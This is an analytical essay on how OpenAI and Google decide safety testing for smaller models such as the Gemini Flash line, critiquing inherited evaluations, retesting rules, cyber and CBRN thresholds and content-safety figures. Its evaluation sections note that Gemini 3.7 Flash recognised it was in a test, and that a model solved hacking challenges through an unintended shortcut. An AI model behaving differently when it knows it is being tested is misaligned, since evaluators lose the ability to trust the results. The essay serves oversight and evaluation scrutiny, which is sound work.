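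A covered model goes through automated tests, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. For "major deployments" only, OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model. Making mini available to every ChatGPT user would be a major deployment in the ordinary sense of the term.

Adler also objected on X that version 2 had dropped OpenAI's earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and he thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had removed this one. The framework's change log lists twelve changes, and none mentions fine-tuned models.

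The wording of the scope clause appears not to have changed since. In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It covers models that those laws define as frontier or systemic-risk, partly by training compute, and the Preparedness Framework remains in force. OpenAI still relied on the April 2025 framework when it rated Astra Critical in September, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows the company using the same levels in November.

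The planned revision may still change it. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its new training practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) already sets a rule by comparison with a named model. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model "of Sol capability or higher", Sol being one of its existing models. A similar rule for safety reports would require OpenAI to compare a small variant with a named model, whereas the scope clause lets it settle the question by saying the variant isn't a frontier model.

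## Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash: relying on tests of the larger model

During 2025, Google's safety reporting on Flash, its faster and cheaper line of models, fell between OpenAI's full report on o3-mini and OpenAI's decision not to publish one for GPT-4.1 mini. Google published a card for each new Flash model with content-safety results for that model, but for severe risks it came to rely on tests of the larger Pro model.

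According to Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* (2025), Google released the model on 5 February 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated 15 April, almost ten weeks later. Nolan and Kahn had reported criticism of the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro six days before that date. Their article did not mention 2.0 Flash, so only the dates connect the criticism with the Flash card.

The Gemini 2.0 Flash model card lists severe-risk tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among its methods, but gives no results from them. Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". It could not simply have relied on tests of its previous large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, because 2.0 Flash beat that model on ten of the card's thirteen benchmarks.

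Two days later, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. He noted that such versions can behave very differently from the original model.

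His objection also applies to Flash, because Google makes its smaller models by distillation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report for the family, describes training them on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so Google keeps only k of them at each position. If k were 2 in the earlier example about Australia's capital, the student would learn the probabilities the teacher gave Canberra and Sydney, but not those it gave the other candidates. Google therefore has to check how the student itself behaves.

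### The argument in the Flash cards

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), updated on 26 June, explains in two sentences why Google relied on tests of the larger 2.5 Pro. Google had tested a preview of Pro and found it below every Critical Capability Level. Because Flash was less capable than Pro, Google was confident that Flash was also "unlikely to reach critical capability levels". Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), published in December, repeats the argument almost word for word, with Gemini 3 Pro as the larger model. European rules allow a similar argument under certain conditions.

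The conclusion follows only if Flash is weaker than Pro in every dangerous skill, Pro fell clearly short of the thresholds, and releasing Flash creates no danger that releasing Pro had not already created. Google states the first assumption explicitly but leaves the other two mostly unstated.

### Is Flash weaker in every dangerous skill?

There is good general evidence that 2.5 Flash is less capable than 2.5 Pro. In Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5*, Flash scores lower than Pro in reasoning, science, mathematics, coding and factual recall. Some of the gaps are wide. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, Flash answered 26.9% of the questions correctly and Pro answered 54.0%. The gap was under four points on GPQA, a set of expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry (82.8% against 86.4%).

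None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous skill directly. o3-mini had already beaten the larger o1 at hacking challenges while trailing it on virology questions, so a model with a lower average score can still score higher on some tests. If Flash outscored Pro on a test for severe risks, Google could no longer assume that Flash was weaker in that domain.

The assumption is shakier for 3 Flash, which Google launched on 17 December 2025, a month after 3 Pro. In the card, Google calls it "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro". But in its launch post, *Gemini 3 Flash*, Google said the model scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software problems, which was higher than 3 Pro's score. Google repeats this comparison as a selling point for developers in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*. 9to5Google (2025) also reported that 3 Flash scored higher than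 3 Pro on MMMU Pro, which tests reasoning about images, and Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools.

Both descriptions can be true if Google means that 3 Flash is weaker overall. But being weaker overall isn't enough to justify relying on the larger model's assessment, because Google sets a separate threshold for each kind of danger. Coding is the general skill most closely related to two of these dangers, cyberattacks and machine-learning research. In Google's cyber tests, the model plans, runs commands and writes scripts, much as it would in a coding job.

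Google also describes 3 Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to Pro's card for its architecture and training data. That doesn't explain how Google made the smaller model. Because 3 Flash is based on Pro, it probably has similar abilities, but further training can make a small model better in one field than the larger model it's based on. The SWE-bench result suggests that something like this happened in coding.

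### How much margin the Pro tests left

2.5 Pro was below every Critical Capability Level, but it had reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google sets this threshold below the Critical Capability Level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next risk assessment. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google reported a significant increase in the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

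Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes the tests that Google relies on for 3 Flash. Google gave 3 Pro 12 hard hacking challenges, each covering a single step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six, and 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of those through an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

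Google also tested 3 Pro on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks with several stages, and it completed none from start to finish. Google's experts concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the Critical Capability Level.

Zero out of 13 is reassuring, but the sample is small. Suppose the challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, and 3 Pro could complete a share p of all such attacks. The chance of seeing no successes would be

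(1 − p)¹³

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.21. The result is therefore compatible with a model that could complete one realistic attack in five. Google itself called these results preliminary.

The margin was wider in other areas. 3 Pro scored substantially below the alert threshold on machine-learning research. In a study with 610 participants, it was more persuasive than printed arguments on most measures, but not significantly more so than 2.5 Pro. Outside testers found that it could save technically trained people time on chemical and biological tasks, but it gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes made them worse off.

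According to its card, 3 Flash "significantly outperforms" 2.5 Pro on a range of benchmarks. Since 2.5 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold, 3 Flash probably had too. Google addresses only the Critical Capability Levels in the 3 Flash card, not the alert. Yet the alert was a warning about what the next models might do, and 3 Flash followed within weeks.

Google's rule for retesting allows this. Google runs the full set of severe-risk tests before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It tests later versions again only if they have meaningful new capabilities or "a material increase in performance", and gives no number for "material". Google decides this using general benchmarks and automated tests, on which a Flash model could score slightly below Pro even if it had improved at one dangerous skill.

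Some of 3 Pro's results came from an earlier version. Google ran its full biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear tests on that version, and outside testers used it too. Google then judged that the final model had not changed materially, and ran limited extra tests in those fields as a precaution. Applying the earlier version's results to 3 Flash therefore requires two inferences, first from that version to the final 3 Pro and then from 3 Pro to 3 Flash.

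If 3 Flash completed some of the 13 newer hacking challenges, the margin was too small. A better way of drawing out 3 Pro's abilities could also show this, since both models might then turn out to be closer to the threshold. Google could have checked the first possibility with fairly little effort, because an automated harness runs the challenges. Relying on Pro is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology testing costs far more and 3 Pro was further from the threshold there.

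### Whether a cheaper, more widely used model adds risk

Gemini 3 Flash replaced 2.5 Flash as the free default in the Gemini app, and Google began making it the default in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search. The Gemini app had 400 million users by June 2025.

Among the severe risks, the number of users matters most for manipulation, which Google's framework still covers and OpenAI's does not. Google also says that its latest framework measures expected additional real-world harm more directly, whereas earlier versions focused mainly on capability. By that standard the number of users should count, but the argument in the 3 Flash model card is based only on capability.

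Price matters too, because Google estimates cyber risk partly by how much a model would cut the cost of an attack. Google charged $10 per million output tokens for 2.5 Pro and $2.50 for 2.5 Flash. Suppose Pro succeeds in 5% of attempts at some task and Flash in only 2%, and both use the same number of tokens. A budget that pays for 50 attempts with Pro pays for 200 with Flash. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

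1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which gives about 92% for Pro and 98% for Flash. Google's own hacking tests work in a similar way, with 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and one success enough to count it as solved.

The success rates in this example are invented, and real attempts are not independent. A model that lacks a skill will fail every time, and a defender may notice repeated failures. Model fees are probably a small part of the cost of a serious attack. I don't expect price alone to move 3 Flash past the threshold, but the example shows how a cheaper model can be more useful for the same money even if each attempt is less likely to succeed.

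Flash could also be more dangerous than Pro if its safeguards were weaker, because an attacker might get more help from a less capable model that refused fewer dangerous requests. Google kept extra protections against cyber and weapons misuse on 3 Pro as a precaution. The 3 Flash card refers readers to Pro's card for its safeguards and gives no separate refusal results for cyber or weapons misuse.

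### The rise in violations on 2.5 Flash

Google does not rely on the larger model's tests for ordinary content safety, and the results in the 2.5 Flash card show why it shouldn't. In Google's automated tests, the share of answers that broke the company's content rules was 8.7 percentage points higher for 2.5 Flash than for 2.0 Flash on text prompts, and 12.9 points higher on prompts with images. The rules cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous instructions, harassment, sexually explicit material and bad medical advice. The card gives only the changes, so a reader can't tell whether the rate on text prompts rose from 1% to 9.7% or from 20% to 28.7%.

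Google explained that it had trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely and to refuse fewer harmless requests. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found them overwhelmingly to be either false positives or "not egregious". The real violations mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often in creative work such as historical fiction.

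This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the increase. The same automated test presumably made mistakes about 2.0 Flash too, so false positives can account for the rise only if the new model triggered more of them. That could happen if 2.5 Flash answered borderline requests that 2.0 Flash had refused. Google didn't publish how many flagged answers were false positives and how many were real but minor violations. Its rules prohibit hateful content even when it isn't egregious.

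Google also ran what it calls assurance evaluations, in which staff outside the development team test the model. The developers see only high-level findings, not the prompts, so they can't train the model to pass. On these tests, 2.5 Flash performed about as well as 2.0 Flash, including on child safety. This is good evidence against a serious decline, though Google gave no figures.

Tests of 2.5 Pro could not have shown how much 2.5 Flash had changed. Even an earlier version of 2.5 Flash was a poor guide to the June version. The preview Google released in April was 4.1 points worse than 2.0 Flash on text, less than half the June version's gap, though it was already 9.6 points worse on images.

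In December, Google reported that violations fell by 3.1 points on text and 2.3 points on images from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash, and that unjustified refusals fell too. A model can therefore become more willing to answer harmless requests without breaking more rules. Google had revised its tests between the two reports, so these figures don't show how much of the earlier increase in violations 3 Flash reversed.

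### Flash-Lite

Google also relied on the severe-risk tests of 2.5 Pro for Flash-Lite, the size below Flash, in its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), dated 22 July. The argument is stronger here because the gap in ability is much larger. Flash-Lite solved 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified problems in a single attempt at best, and 2.5 Pro solved 59.6%.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (March 2026) departs from this pattern. Google describes the model as based on 3 Pro, but relies on tests of the newer 3.1 Pro in Deep Think, a mode for longer reasoning. Google chose that combination because it was the most capable available, and said its assessments had shown Flash-Lite to be weaker than 3.1 Pro. The tested model therefore only has to be stronger than the small variant, even if Google built the variant from a different model.

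The smaller models' content-safety results did not all change in the same direction. The table shows the change in violation rate, in percentage points, so a plus sign means the newer model had a higher rate.

| Model | Compared with | Text | Several languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash | 1.5 Pro | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| 2.5 Flash, April preview | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 |
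| 2.5 Flash, June | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning off | 2.0 Flash-Lite | +1.2 | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning on | 2.0 Flash-Lite | +3.7 | +1.1 | −5.6 |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 |

The sizes of the changes are hard to compare because the models have different predecessors and Google keeps changing the tests, but the directions are still informative. On images, 2.5 Flash did clearly worse than its predecessor and 2.5 Flash-Lite did slightly better than its own, although Google released both within a month. Turning on Flash-Lite's reasoning made its text result worse and its image result better. Google would have misjudged Flash-Lite if it had carried over Flash's results.

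For severe risks, the method works only while Google has already tested a stronger model. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*, Gemini 3.6 Flash was consistently beating 3.1 Pro on benchmarks, and Google had still not released 3.5 Pro.

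## Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash: when the smaller model overtakes the larger one

Flash became Google's leading line of models in 2026 because Google never publicly released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model that should have stayed ahead of it. Google had presented 3.5 Pro at its I/O conference and planned to release it around the middle of the year, but in July it released three cheaper models instead. Financial Express' *Google takes on OpenAI, Anthropic with faster Gemini Flash AI models* reported that partners were still testing 3.5 Pro and that Google would launch it once it met its performance targets. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August without giving a date for 3.5 Pro, according to The Straits Times' *Google debuts new Gemini Flash while top AI model still delayed*. Google later shelved 3.5 Pro, as United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model*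 (October 2026).

The delay weakened Google's case for relying on tests of the larger model, because no Pro model with published results was clearly stronger than the newest Flash.

### How Google's argument changed

In December 2025, Google argued that 3 Flash was unlikely to be dangerous because it was less capable than 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, does not make this argument for 3.5 Flash. It says that the model excels at coding and at working as an agent, and that it has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" relevant to severe risks compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

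A model can meet that description and still be somewhat better than Pro at a dangerous skill, as long as the improvement isn't "material". The old argument depended only on which model was more capable, while the new one also depends on how much better Flash is and how far below the threshold Pro was.

| Model | Card published (2026) | Basis for the severe-risk conclusion | Severe-risk tests reported for the model itself |
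|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | May | Results for 3.1 Pro | Cyber |
| 3.6 Flash | July | Results for 3.1 Pro | Cyber |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | July | Results for 3.1 Pro | None |
| 3.7 Flash | August | Its own full assessment | All areas |
| 3.8 Flash | September | Results for 3.7 Flash | None |

Google tested 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash only for cyber risks because of what it calls a "safety buffer", which it explains in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Suppose a tested model has dangerous ability C, a later model adds Δ, and the Critical Capability Level is T. The later model stays below the level if

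C + Δ < T

Google sets its alert threshold, A, below T. If the tested model is below A, a later model would have to gain more than T − A to reach the Critical Capability Level. Google assumes no model will gain that much before the next regular tests.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold in every area except cyber. The buffer in that area was partly used up, so Google ran more tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash and found both below the Critical Capability Level. Google gave no scores in either model card, so readers can't tell how close the models came to that level.

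### Gemini 3.6 Flash compared with 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) calls 3.1 Pro the company's "most generally capable model" at the time of publication, but the card's benchmark table shows 3.6 Flash ahead of 3.1 Pro on every test. The table below adds scores for the cheaper Flash-Lite from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026).

| Benchmark | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
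|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software problems (SWE-Bench Pro) | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% | 54.2% |
| Long software projects (DeepSWE) | 12% | 37% | 49% | Not given |
| Coding from a command line (Terminal-bench 2.1) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 54.0% |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% | 39.2% |
| Professional tasks (GDPVal-AA, Elo rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 | 1140 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% | 74.0% |
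| Reading charts without tools (CharXiv) | 83.3% | 84.2% | 85.2% | 74.5% |
| Long inputs of 128,000 tokens (MRCR) | 84.9% | 77.3% | 91.8% | 72.2% |

Some of these gaps are very large. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and on the usual scale a lead of 456 points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−456/400)) ≈ 0.93

So a judge would prefer 3.6 Flash's work to 3.1 Pro's about 93% of the time. 3.5 Flash was already ahead of 3.1 Pro on seven of these eight benchmarks.

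3.1 Pro could still be the more capable model overall, because the table covers coding, office work, computer use, charts and long inputs, but not factual knowledge or science. In 2025, 2.5 Pro answered twice as many factual questions correctly as 2.5 Flash, and questions about weapons depend heavily on specialist knowledge.

Google also ran most of its severe-risk tests of 3.1 Pro in Deep Think, its mode for longer reasoning, so the version it tested was probably stronger in some areas than the one in the benchmark table. This doesn't apply to cyber, where Google found that Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for the extra computation.

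The claim that 3.6 Flash shows no material increase in the risk areas could also be true, because a model can get much better at finishing software projects without getting better at breaking into well-defended networks.

The MLE-Bench result is harder to explain away. OpenAI used that benchmark in January 2025 to judge whether o3-mini could do machine-learning research on its own, so it is at least close to a severe-risk test. 3.6 Flash scored one and a half times as high as 3.1 Pro. Google claimed that there had been no material increase, and it could not defend that claim by arguing that 3.6 Flash is still far from its threshold. That argument would be reasonable in itself, because the threshold requires AI progress to speed up substantially compared with historical rates, and winning contests is a long way from that.

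To support its claim, Google would need to run the same severe-risk tests on both models, with the same tools and amount of compute, and publish the scores side by side. For machine-learning research, it could use RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, on a scale adjusted to human performance, up from 3 Pro's 1.04. In one task, 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

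Google could publish the results of the extra cyber tests it ran on 3.6 Flash. Biology tests would cost more because they need experts, but automated question sets would at least show whether 3.6 Flash had moved ahead.

### The rule for retesting

Google's rule on when a later model needs new tests is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April. A later version of a model needs a new full assessment only if it meets two conditions:

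1. It has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google believes the increase could materially undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

Google checks for the first condition after each round of post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour and skills. It compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, and considers the model's size, which model it was built from, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. To check the second condition, Google "may" run lighter versions of its severe-risk tests.

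Comparing each model with the last fully tested one is a sensible precaution. If Google compared 3.6 Flash only with 3.5 Flash, and 3.5 Flash only with 3 Flash, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering new tests.

Size and provenance are less useful here. Smaller models used to be weaker as a rule, but 3.6 Flash's scores show how quickly training can reverse the order. Google built 3.6 Flash from 3.5 Flash, which it built from 3 Flash. Because 3.1 Pro descends separately from 3 Pro, 3.6 Flash is not a later version of it in the ordinary sense.

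3.6 Flash seems to meet the first condition easily on general benchmarks. Whether it needed a full assessment should then have depended on the second condition, and so on how much room 3.1 Pro's results had left. In the card, Google used the wording of the first condition but applied it only to the risk areas. Google may have reached the right answer, but it left out the part of the explanation that an outsider would most want to check.

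Google's duties also depend on how it classifies the model. If 3.6 Flash was a new frontier model, Google had to assess it fully before release. If it was a later version of an existing model, the two conditions applied. For models "not on the frontier", Google says only that it "may" check whether capability has changed enough to need a full assessment. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind uses "frontier models" to mean its most powerful foundation models, and by July that description fitted 3.6 Flash at least as well as 3.1 Pro.

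The outside commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes the new version as an improvement, partly because it is clearer about when Google reassesses new models. But the commentary also criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgment. The framework doesn't commit Google to involving outside experts at any particular point, or specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. These gaps matter for a model like 3.6 Flash, because Google alone decides whether an improvement is "material".

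### What Google found when it tested 3.7 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a direct assessment of the model in all of Google's risk areas, but doesn't explain why this model got a full assessment when 3.6 Flash had not. Google tests models after large improvements and at fixed intervals, and either could be the reason. The score on DeepSWE rose from 48.6% to 65.3%, and the score on a harder version of Terminal-bench rose from 5.4% to 14.9%. Six months had also passed since Google assessed 3.1 Pro.

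On release day, Google also began using the model in Gemini Spark, an agent that runs around the clock and acts on a subscriber's behalf. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Spark is available to paying subscribers in more than 160 countries.

The April framework had added a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, which sits below the Critical Capability Level and covers harm that would be significant but not severe. It differs from an alert threshold, which is only an early warning. Google has set Tracked Capability Levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the circumstances it is running in.

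3.7 Flash reached none of the Tracked or Critical Capability Levels, but it did reach two alert thresholds.

| Area | 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3.7 Flash, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Below the alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
| Cyber | Alert threshold reached | Alert threshold reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
| Machine-learning research | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
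| Stealth and situational awareness | Below the alert threshold, under an older definition | Below the Tracked Capability Level |

The most important change is in the CBRN result. In February, Google found that 3.1 Pro could give accurate and actionable information but not complete enough instructions for the critical stages of an attack. In August, experts who tried to misuse 3.7 Flash did modestly better than people using the web, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google still placed the model below the Critical Capability Level because the average results were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

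Google's two conclusions about CBRN are hard to reconcile. It ruled out the lower, Tracked level because 3.7 Flash lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete "priority harm journeys", the sequences of steps that lead to an attack. Yet it reported the alert for the higher, Critical level because some experts had completed the full sequence in both scenarios. The two tests may have used different scenarios, or Google may think that less skilled attackers couldn't do what its experts did. The GovAI writer had already complained that the framework doesn't explain how "significant" CBRN harm differs from "severe" harm, and this result shows why the distinction needs explaining.

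In cyber, Google reported only that 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. It didn't report how many challenges the model solved, so the card doesn't show whether 3.7 Flash was closer to that level than 3.1 Pro.

In studies with human participants, 3.7 Flash showed some ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations, but not enough to reach the alert threshold for manipulation. Google cautioned that its tests might understate the model's ability and that attackers could operate at a larger scale.

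In machine-learning research, the model could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't connect them into a whole research project without human help. Google published no RE-Bench score to compare with 3.1 Pro's.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was about as good as 3.1 Pro at stealth and better at situational awareness. It could recognise that it was in a test, but it could not get around the test's restrictions. This recognition makes the other results harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

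### Whether the inherited assessments had missed something

The direct tests did not contradict Google's main conclusion that 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash were unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level. Even 3.7 Flash, which was stronger than both, didn't reach one. The safety buffer worked as Google intended in CBRN, because 3.7 Flash crossed the alert threshold without reaching the Critical Capability Level.

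But Google had also claimed that the two earlier models showed no material increase over 3.1 Pro in the risk areas, and the CBRN result makes this less certain. The increase may have come entirely with 3.7 Flash. Or 3.6 Flash, or even 3.5 Flash, may have already crossed the alert threshold, and Google missed it because it reported no extra CBRN tests on those models. Google's tests may also have become better at drawing out dangerous abilities since February.

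General biology benchmarks don't show whether 3.6 Flash was above or below the alert threshold, because 3.7 Flash's gains over it were moderate. On LABBench2, a set of practical biology research tasks, 3.7 Flash scored 82.1% and 3.6 Flash scored 76.1%. On the easier part of BioMysteryBench, a test of reasoning about biological data, they scored 87.1% and 80.6%. Google could find out by running its August tests on 3.6 Flash.

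If 3.5 Flash had in fact crossed the threshold, the main effect would have been a delay of about three months in the work that follows an alert. Under the framework, Google then analyses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and prepares a response. The practical harm was probably limited, because Google had already strengthened its CBRN and cyber safeguards for 3.6 Flash in July, and it updated them again for 3.7 Flash. It published no figures on how often those safeguards stop dangerous requests.

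Google also published a separate Frontier Safety Framework report for Gemini 3.7, but only after the model's release. In the first version of the card, Google DeepMind promised to publish the report "shortly", and it later added a link. In the meantime, customers were using the model while outsiders had only the card's summary.

Even so, Google published a full report for 3.7 Flash, which it had not done for 3.1 Pro. In late July, Google's frontier safety page still listed Gemini 3 Pro as the only model with a full report, and the 3.1 Pro card referred readers there for details. The 3.7 Flash report was the second full report for the Gemini 3 family, although in 2025 Google had promised Fortune only one per family.

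### 3.8 Flash and the return to inherited results

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out three weeks after last release*). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) went back to relying on another model's results, this time those of 3.7 Flash. As before, it argued that the new model showed no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in the risk areas and was therefore unlikely to breach a Tracked or Critical Capability Level.

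This inference has a better starting point than the one for 3.6 Flash, because Google built 3.8 Flash directly from 3.7 Flash and the tests were recent. But Google advertised 3.8 Flash as an improvement in software engineering and office work, so it can't argue that a weaker model must be safe if a stronger one is. The conclusion holds only if the gain is smaller than the remaining margin.

That margin was smaller than before, because 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both cyber and CBRN. In May and July, Google said it ran extra cyber tests on each new Flash model because of an earlier cyber alert. By September, that reason applied to CBRN as well as cyber, but Google reported no extra tests of 3.8 Flash in either area. A few automated cyber tests would have been a modest precaution.

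3.8 Flash also had a wider release. Within the Gemini app, Google had used 3.7 Flash only for Spark, but it offered 3.8 Flash in the app generally and in AI Mode. Google therefore gave most users a different version from the one it had tested in full.

Google did run content-safety tests on every new model. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and a plus sign means a worse result.

| Model | Compared with | Violations, text | Violations, several languages | Violations, images | Unjustified refusals |
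|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +5.32 |

The largest setback for a Flash model was a 5.4-point rise in violations across several languages on 3.8 Flash. Google called this a slight regression, although it is almost the same size as the improvement it reported for 3.6 Flash two months earlier. The two changes may not cancel out, because Google keeps revising its tests.

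Google's reviewers found that nearly all the flagged answers were false positives or not egregious, and its red-teamers judged 3.8 Flash similar to or better than 3.7 Flash overall. The card doesn't identify the languages in which the model did worse. People who use the model in those languages would want to know that it did worse, and they couldn't have learned this from tests of 3.7 Flash.

### Flash-Lite and Flash Cyber

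The case for relying on 3.1 Pro's test results is stronger for 3.5 Flash-Lite than for 3.6 Flash. Flash-Lite trailed 3.1 Pro on most of the benchmarks Google published for both, by almost 20 points in command-line coding. But it tied with 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro and had a much higher rating for professional tasks. A year earlier, 2.5 Flash-Lite had been far behind 2.5 Pro on real software problems, so even Google's cheapest line was catching up with the Pro models whose test results were used for it.

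Google reported no extra cyber tests for Flash-Lite, although it had run them for 3.6 Flash in the same month. This seems defensible given the gap in command-line coding, which is close to what a hacking test requires. Flash-Lite's content-safety results improved partly because the model had become more cautious. It broke the rules less often than its predecessor on text prompts, but Google acknowledged that it was also more likely to refuse sensitive questions.

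In July, Google also released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it designed to find and repair security flaws and built into CodeMender, its automated tool for securing software. The general argument for Flash fails for this model because Google made it to be better at this skill. Kevin Bankston had worried about this sort of specialised version in 2025.

Google dealt with the risk by restricting access. Financial Express reported that only governments and verified security partners could use the model in a limited pilot, because a tool that finds flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The framework also lets Google skip a full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. Restricting access reduces the chance of misuse but doesn't show outsiders how capable the model is.

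Google followed it with a second version in September, as iClarified reported in *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

### Gemini 4

Google's newer general models are named after chemical elements instead of being called Pro or Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety documents, dates the latest card for Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October 2026. Google still uses the Flash name for more specialised products, including Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, whose card is dated 5 November, and text-to-speech models that share a card from September.

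The same problem arises under Google's new model names. In November, Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, which it places between the Hydrogen and Carbon models. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reported Google's claim that Neon matches or beats Carbon in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks while costing 60% less. If that is right, Google can't infer that Neon is safe on the grounds that it is weaker than Carbon. It would have to test Neon itself or show that Carbon's results left enough safety margin to cover a somewhat stronger model. Google also planned a cyber version of Neon for security professionals in its Fairwind Program.

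Google announced at the same time that it would discontinue Gemini 3.1 Pro but keep offering 3.5 Flash-Lite to paying subscribers. Once 3.1 Pro is gone, outside testers will be unable to run the two models side by side to check the comparison behind Google's conclusion about severe risks from Flash-Lite.

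## Small models in OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 families

In August 2025, four months after releasing GPT-4.1 mini and nano without a safety report, OpenAI covered the whole GPT-5 family in one document, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It describes two large models: main, which answers quickly, and thinking, which reasons before it answers. Each has a mini version. OpenAI also sells developers an even smaller version of thinking, called thinking-nano, which it presents as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano.

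Most of the report concerns the two large models. An appendix covers main-mini, thinking-mini and thinking-nano on four tests: ordinary requests for forbidden content, harder requests modelled on real conversations, jailbreaks, and harmful prompts that include images. It has nothing on prompt injection, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or conflicts between instructions. The lack of a test for conflicting instructions is unfortunate because o4-mini, the model thinking-mini replaced, had been much easier than o3 to push into disobeying its instructions.

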